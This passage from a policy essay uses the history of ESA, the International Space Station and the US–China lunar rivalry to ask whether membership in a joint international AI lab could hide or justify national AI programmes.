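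Keeping the weights in one guarded place would reduce the danger of leakage but would also weaken the insurance that makes a joint lab attractive to rivals. Members with only remote access could lose it in a dispute. They would depend on the lab's host much as the buyer of a sealed centrifuge depends on its maker for replacements. France and the United States could accept that dependence because Urenco's owners were their allies. China and the United States would each be much less likely to accept it if the lab were in the other country.

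## Cover for national programmes: the space agencies

A government that fears losing access to a joint lab has a good reason to keep a national lab in reserve. Critics suspect that some governments would belong to both for a worse reason, to make a national programme easier to defend or hide. Space agencies are a useful test of this suspicion because governments have run shared and national space programmes side by side for half a century, and much of the technology has military uses.

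### What cover would look like

Membership could provide cover in four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| What membership does | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Makes a government look cooperative | Internal papers that give appearances as the reason for joining, or a token contribution beside a large national programme |
| Justifies national spending | Budget requests that cite the joint lab but pay for things it doesn't need |
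| Weakens calls for binding limits | Ministers who point to their membership when they reject a treaty |
| Conceals work | Staff, chips or money that the accounts assign to the joint lab but the national programme uses |

The United States once used a shared science project to make its satellite programme look peaceful. NSC 5520, a National Security Council paper from May 1955, recommended launching a small scientific satellite as part of the International Geophysical Year, a research programme involving dozens of countries. The international setting would emphasise the satellite's peaceful purpose. The flight would also test whether other countries accepted satellites passing overhead, because the United States wanted to launch spy satellites later. At the time, other governments could see only a contribution to science. Historians know about the spy satellite motive because the United States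 later declassified the paper.

A hedge against the joint lab's failure can look like cover, but it should shrink as the joint lab proves reliable. Suppose a national lab would be worth €50 billion to a government if the joint lab collapsed or cut it off, and nothing otherwise. If the government puts the chance of this at 20 percent, it has reason to spend up to €10 billion on the national lab. If the chance falls to 5 percent, it should spend no more than €2.5 billion. If it kept spending €10 billion, hedging alone would not explain the amount. A government also has little reason to hide a genuine hedge, since partners who know about it are less likely to threaten a cut-off.

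### The European Space Agency

European states founded the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1975 to cooperate "for exclusively peaceful purposes", according to its convention, as quoted by the Canadian Space Agency. All members pay for a mandatory science programme and choose whether to join optional ones, which include rockets, navigation and human spaceflight. The mandatory programme once made up most of ESA's work, but by 2016 it had fallen to around 15 percent of the budget, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Provenance of the ESA budget for 2016* (2017). Members therefore decide for themselves how to spend most of what they give the agency.

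Member countries also get most of their contributions back as contracts. Under a rule called geographical return, ESA compares a country's share of contract value, weighted by type of work, with its share of contributions. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* calls the ratio of the two the industrial return coefficient and gives 0.98 as an example of a minimum. A country that pays 20 percent of the contributions and receives 18 percent of the weighted contract value has a coefficient of 0.9, so under that minimum ESA would have to send it more work. Companies that bid must therefore choose partners partly by nationality.

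The rule encourages members to contribute more but can complicate projects, according to European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*. For a new competition among rocket companies, ESA has discussed letting them form teams freely and adjusting each country's contribution once the winners are known.

Geographical return gives ESA members a legitimate reason to spend at home. A country whose companies can't build satellites will struggle to win contracts worth what it paid in, so it has to develop its industry first. That reason could also be an excuse for building up military suppliers, because companies that learn to build parts for ESA can sell them to their own countries' armed forces. If a joint AI lab promised each member a share of the work, it would be just as hard to tell why a member was spending on AI at home.

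France created its national agency, CNES, in 1961, before ESA existed. West Germany and Italy set up central space agencies only in the late 1980s, more than a decade after ESA began. All three countries use their national agencies to manage their ESA contributions as well as their own projects, so these agencies largely support ESA. The countries compete most sharply over rockets. ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025* describes France as determined to keep rocket-building in its own industry, while Germany may promote younger companies such as Isar Aerospace. France has also long been sceptical of geographical return, which spreads work beyond its established manufacturers.

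ESA's members agreed a record three-year budget in November 2025. The country figures come from Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers*, and the final total comes from ESA (2025).

| Billions of euros | 2022 pledge | 2025 pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.48 | 5.07 | +46% |
| France | 3.14 | 3.60 | +15% |
| Italy | 3.06 | 3.46 | +13% |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.85 | +101% |
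| All contributors | 16.9 | 22.3 | +32% |

National spending rose at the same time. Two months before the meeting, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced €35 billion for military space by 2030, roughly four times as much per year as Germany's ESA pledge. The shared budget had not crowded out national effort, and both probably grew for the same reasons, including the war in Ukraine and the fear of depending on foreign suppliers. Germany also wasn't using ESA as cover, since Pistorius openly announced and defended the national programme as a military one.

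ESA is moving closer to defence. At the November meeting, it approved a plan to strengthen security and defence cooperation, according to AFP's *Europe secures record space budget to boost indepedence* (2025). A founding commitment to peaceful purposes may therefore become less restrictive once members feel threatened, even if nobody amends the text.

### Russia and the space station

The International Space Station (ISS) is a harder test because it brought together two countries that had recently been enemies. The United States had already recruited Europe, Canada and Japan to a planned station when it invited Russia to join in 1993.

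The American programme was close to cancellation. In June 1993 it survived a House of Representatives vote by 216 to 215. A year later, with Russia as a partner, the House approved it by more than 100 votes, according to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001). The shared project had helped to justify spending by a national agency. NASA spent the money on the station, so this was ordinary political persuasion rather than cover for other spending.

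American officials also wanted to keep Russian engineers busy. After the Soviet collapse, Russia's space industry lost most of its government orders, and officials feared that its rocket specialists would work for countries such as Iran and Iraq. When Vice President Al Gore announced Russia's entry in September 1993, he said Russia had agreed to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common limits on missile exports. The United States promised $400 million for station work. NASA paid about $800 million between 1994 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extending NASA's Exemption from the Iran, North Korea, and Syria Nonproliferation Act* (2008).

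The best evidence that this worked comes from ten experts whose views Logsdon and Millar collected in December 2000 for a NASA-funded assessment. Nearly all thought the station had significantly changed Russia's space sector. The Russian Space Agency had trained staff in export control and rejected a proposed contract with Taiwan. Hardly any major station contractors had been publicly accused of serious export violations, while companies without station contracts had often looked for riskier customers.

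That comparison probably overstates the station's effect, because companies with products NASA wanted were likely to have other Western customers. One sceptical expert added that the station could employ only a small part of Russia's rocket community, and that basic missile technology was fifty years old and widely available.

Russian help reached Iran anyway. The Congressional Research Service describes reports from 1996 that Russian organisations were supplying Iran's missile programme with training, materials, and technology for guidance and engines. In 1998 a US commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that this help had greatly accelerated the programme. Western and Israeli sources accused the Russian Space Agency, NASA's partner, of complicity, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (1998). If they were right, a member of the shared project was complicit in the transfers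 its membership was meant to prevent. But these were accusations, and the experts in 2000 thought Russia's space companies had behaved better than its nuclear industry.

Western money seems to have influenced individual scientists. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists presented in 2005, found that about 20 percent would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less willing, while Russian grants made no difference. The survey didn't cover rocket engineers, and it measured what people said they would consider.

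Keeping experts at home also doesn't stop them from teaching. Parrish and Robinson (2000) argue that Russian know-how increasingly spread through foreign students instead of emigrants. In July 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. A joint AI lab that employed a country's best researchers would have the same problem, since those researchers could advise a national lab without leaving their jobs.

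In 2000 Congress tried to use the station as leverage over Russia by banning most station payments to it unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop weapons transfers to Iran. By 2008 no president had done so. But in 2004 President George W. Bush decided to retire the space shuttle in 2010, which would leave Russia's Soyuz as the only way to reach the station. Congress exempted Soyuz flights from the ban in 2005 and extended the exemption in September 2008, the month after Russia's war in Georgia. Congress couldn't wait for relations to improve, because a Soyuz took 36 months to build and NASA needed to order the spacecraft for 2012.

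The threat to withhold payment stopped being effective as American dependence grew. The same could happen in a joint AI lab if one member supplied essential chips, electricity or researchers. The other members might then tolerate that member's national programme even if it broke the lab's rules.

### Military work outside the station

Station members kept their own military space programmes. Two of the Russian companies with most to gain from the station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built military spacecraft and missile parts. One of Logsdon and Millar's experts warned that engineers could use insights from civilian cooperation to improve military research. Another worried more about Russian weakness, because Russia's system for detecting missile attacks was deteriorating and might give a false alarm. On that view, some military benefit to a rival could make both sides safer.

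Membership did little to restrain military behaviour. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules. The United States created a separate Space Force in 2019. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* reports that the compromise defence bill for 2026 would write President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence programme into law.

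None of this needed the station as cover. The United States did not cite the station when it rejected a treaty on space weapons that Russia and China proposed in 2008. It objected that the treaty could not be verified and did not cover missiles fired from the ground. The station and the military programmes mostly went on separately, which casts doubt on both the claim that the station served as cover and the hope that cooperation in one field will produce restraint in another.

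### Whether exclusion caused China's station

China stayed outside the ISS. In October 2007 its vice minister of science and technology expressed interest in taking part, but in 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting Chinese visitors. An exception requires NASA to certify that the activity poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology, and Congress later added an FBI review. NASA can still meet Chinese officials at multilateral events.

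China now has its own space station, Tiangong. Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) attributes this "almost entirely" to American exclusion. Former space executive Dan Hart makes the more cautious claim that exclusion strengthened China's resolve to build an independent and competitive station, in a debate with the China analyst Dean Cheng (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?*, 2025).

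The dates count against the stronger claim. According to the website Bricks in Space, China adopted a three-step plan for human spaceflight in 1992: a crewed spacecraft, a short-term laboratory and a long-term modular station. China launched the first laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011, five months after the amendment passed, so its engineers must have started work long before the amendment. The United States had already avoided close cooperation with China in space before 2011, but the 1992 plan predates even Russia's invitation to the ISS.

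Including China in the ISS might still have changed its plan for a national station. Russia had been preparing a successor to Mir, but when it joined the ISS it used the core module for the shared station, which absorbed the national project. But Russia could barely pay its engineers in 1993, while China in 2007 had a fast-growing economy and a programme that was going well. Membership would probably have delayed or shrunk Tiangong without preventing it.

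Exclusion could have influenced China's plans for the Moon more. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA*, written after a 2013 space congress in Beijing, reported that China had not yet decided what to do after its space station. China therefore made its main lunar decisions knowing that NASA could hardly work with it.

Exclusion and rivalry may also have a common cause. In The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years*, Cheng argues that cooperation in space follows better relations instead of creating them. He cites the 1975 docking of an American and a Soviet spacecraft, which he calls "a product of détente". If he is right, lifting the ban in 2011 would have produced a few joint experiments and left both countries' main plans unchanged. The ban did not obviously achieve much either. China's programme kept advancing, and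 even Cheng defends the ban mainly as a guard against excessive optimism.

### Two programmes for the Moon

The United States and China now lead rival lunar programmes. In April 2026 NASA's Artemis II mission took astronauts around the Moon. NASA originally planned to land Artemis III there, but its crew will now practise docking with commercial landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* reports that Artemis IV is due to land in 2028 and that China aims to land before 2030. NASA added the test flight while telling the public that it is in a race, which shows that racing doesn't always mean skipping precautions.

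The United States and China have each gathered partners in space. In October 2026 Vietnam became the 78th country to sign the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring space, as Shaw (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. China's planned International Lunar Research Station has 17 countries and international organisations as partners, according to Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026). The two totals aren't comparable, because a country can sign the Accords without building anything. In November a Pakistani became the first foreign astronaut aboard China's space station, Tiangong.

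Both programmes depend on national spending and decisions, but some of the cooperation with their partners is real. China has lent lunar samples to scientists in six countries, including the United States, and its next two lunar missions are due to carry foreign instruments. It could have offered less if it wanted only good publicity.

Rivalry has done more than partnership to give NASA freedom to act. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that "the latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China" and that little of the past year's progress would otherwise have been possible (Foust, 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). If AI budgets work the same way, a government seeking more money for its national lab will gain more from pointing to a foreign competitor than from citing its membership of a joint lab, and China would be that competitor if the joint lab excluded it.

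### From space to AI

China already has an AI programme, but a joint AI lab that excluded it could encourage it to form a rival lab with other excluded states. A country might be able to join both. Russia is still an ISS partner, but it has committed to building a lunar power station with China by 2036, according to Space Daily's *Russia has committed to a joint lunar power station with China* (2026). Thailand has joined both lunar coalitions. A country that belonged to both AI labs could carry methods between them.

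Military work would be harder to separate from civilian work than it was on the space station. A crew module can't serve as a missile, even if the same company builds both, but the same AI model can serve both civilian and military users. If the joint lab's charter excluded military work, members would do it in their national labs, where partners couldn't see it, and the joint lab would mostly reveal civilian programmes, which worry members least.

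Space programmes are also much easier to watch than AI labs. Radars and telescopes can track launches and space stations. When China called off its Chang'e-7 lunar mission in August 2026, the rocket was already on the launch pad, and NASA's administrator publicly discussed the delay within weeks. A lab that trains a model and keeps it for internal use gives rivals no comparable sign. Concealment is therefore a more serious danger for AI than for the space agencies, where there is little evidence of it.

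A national AI programme could also grow faster than a space programme. China took three decades to get from its 1992 plan to a finished station, so other governments had time to watch the programme grow and decide how to respond. A country could turn a reserve of AI chips into a racing programme within days. Until it did, its partners would struggle to tell whether it was hedging or using the joint lab as cover. They could check whether the reserve shrank as the joint lab proved reliable, but they would need several years of budgets to see this, and a national lab might overtake the joint one in a few months.
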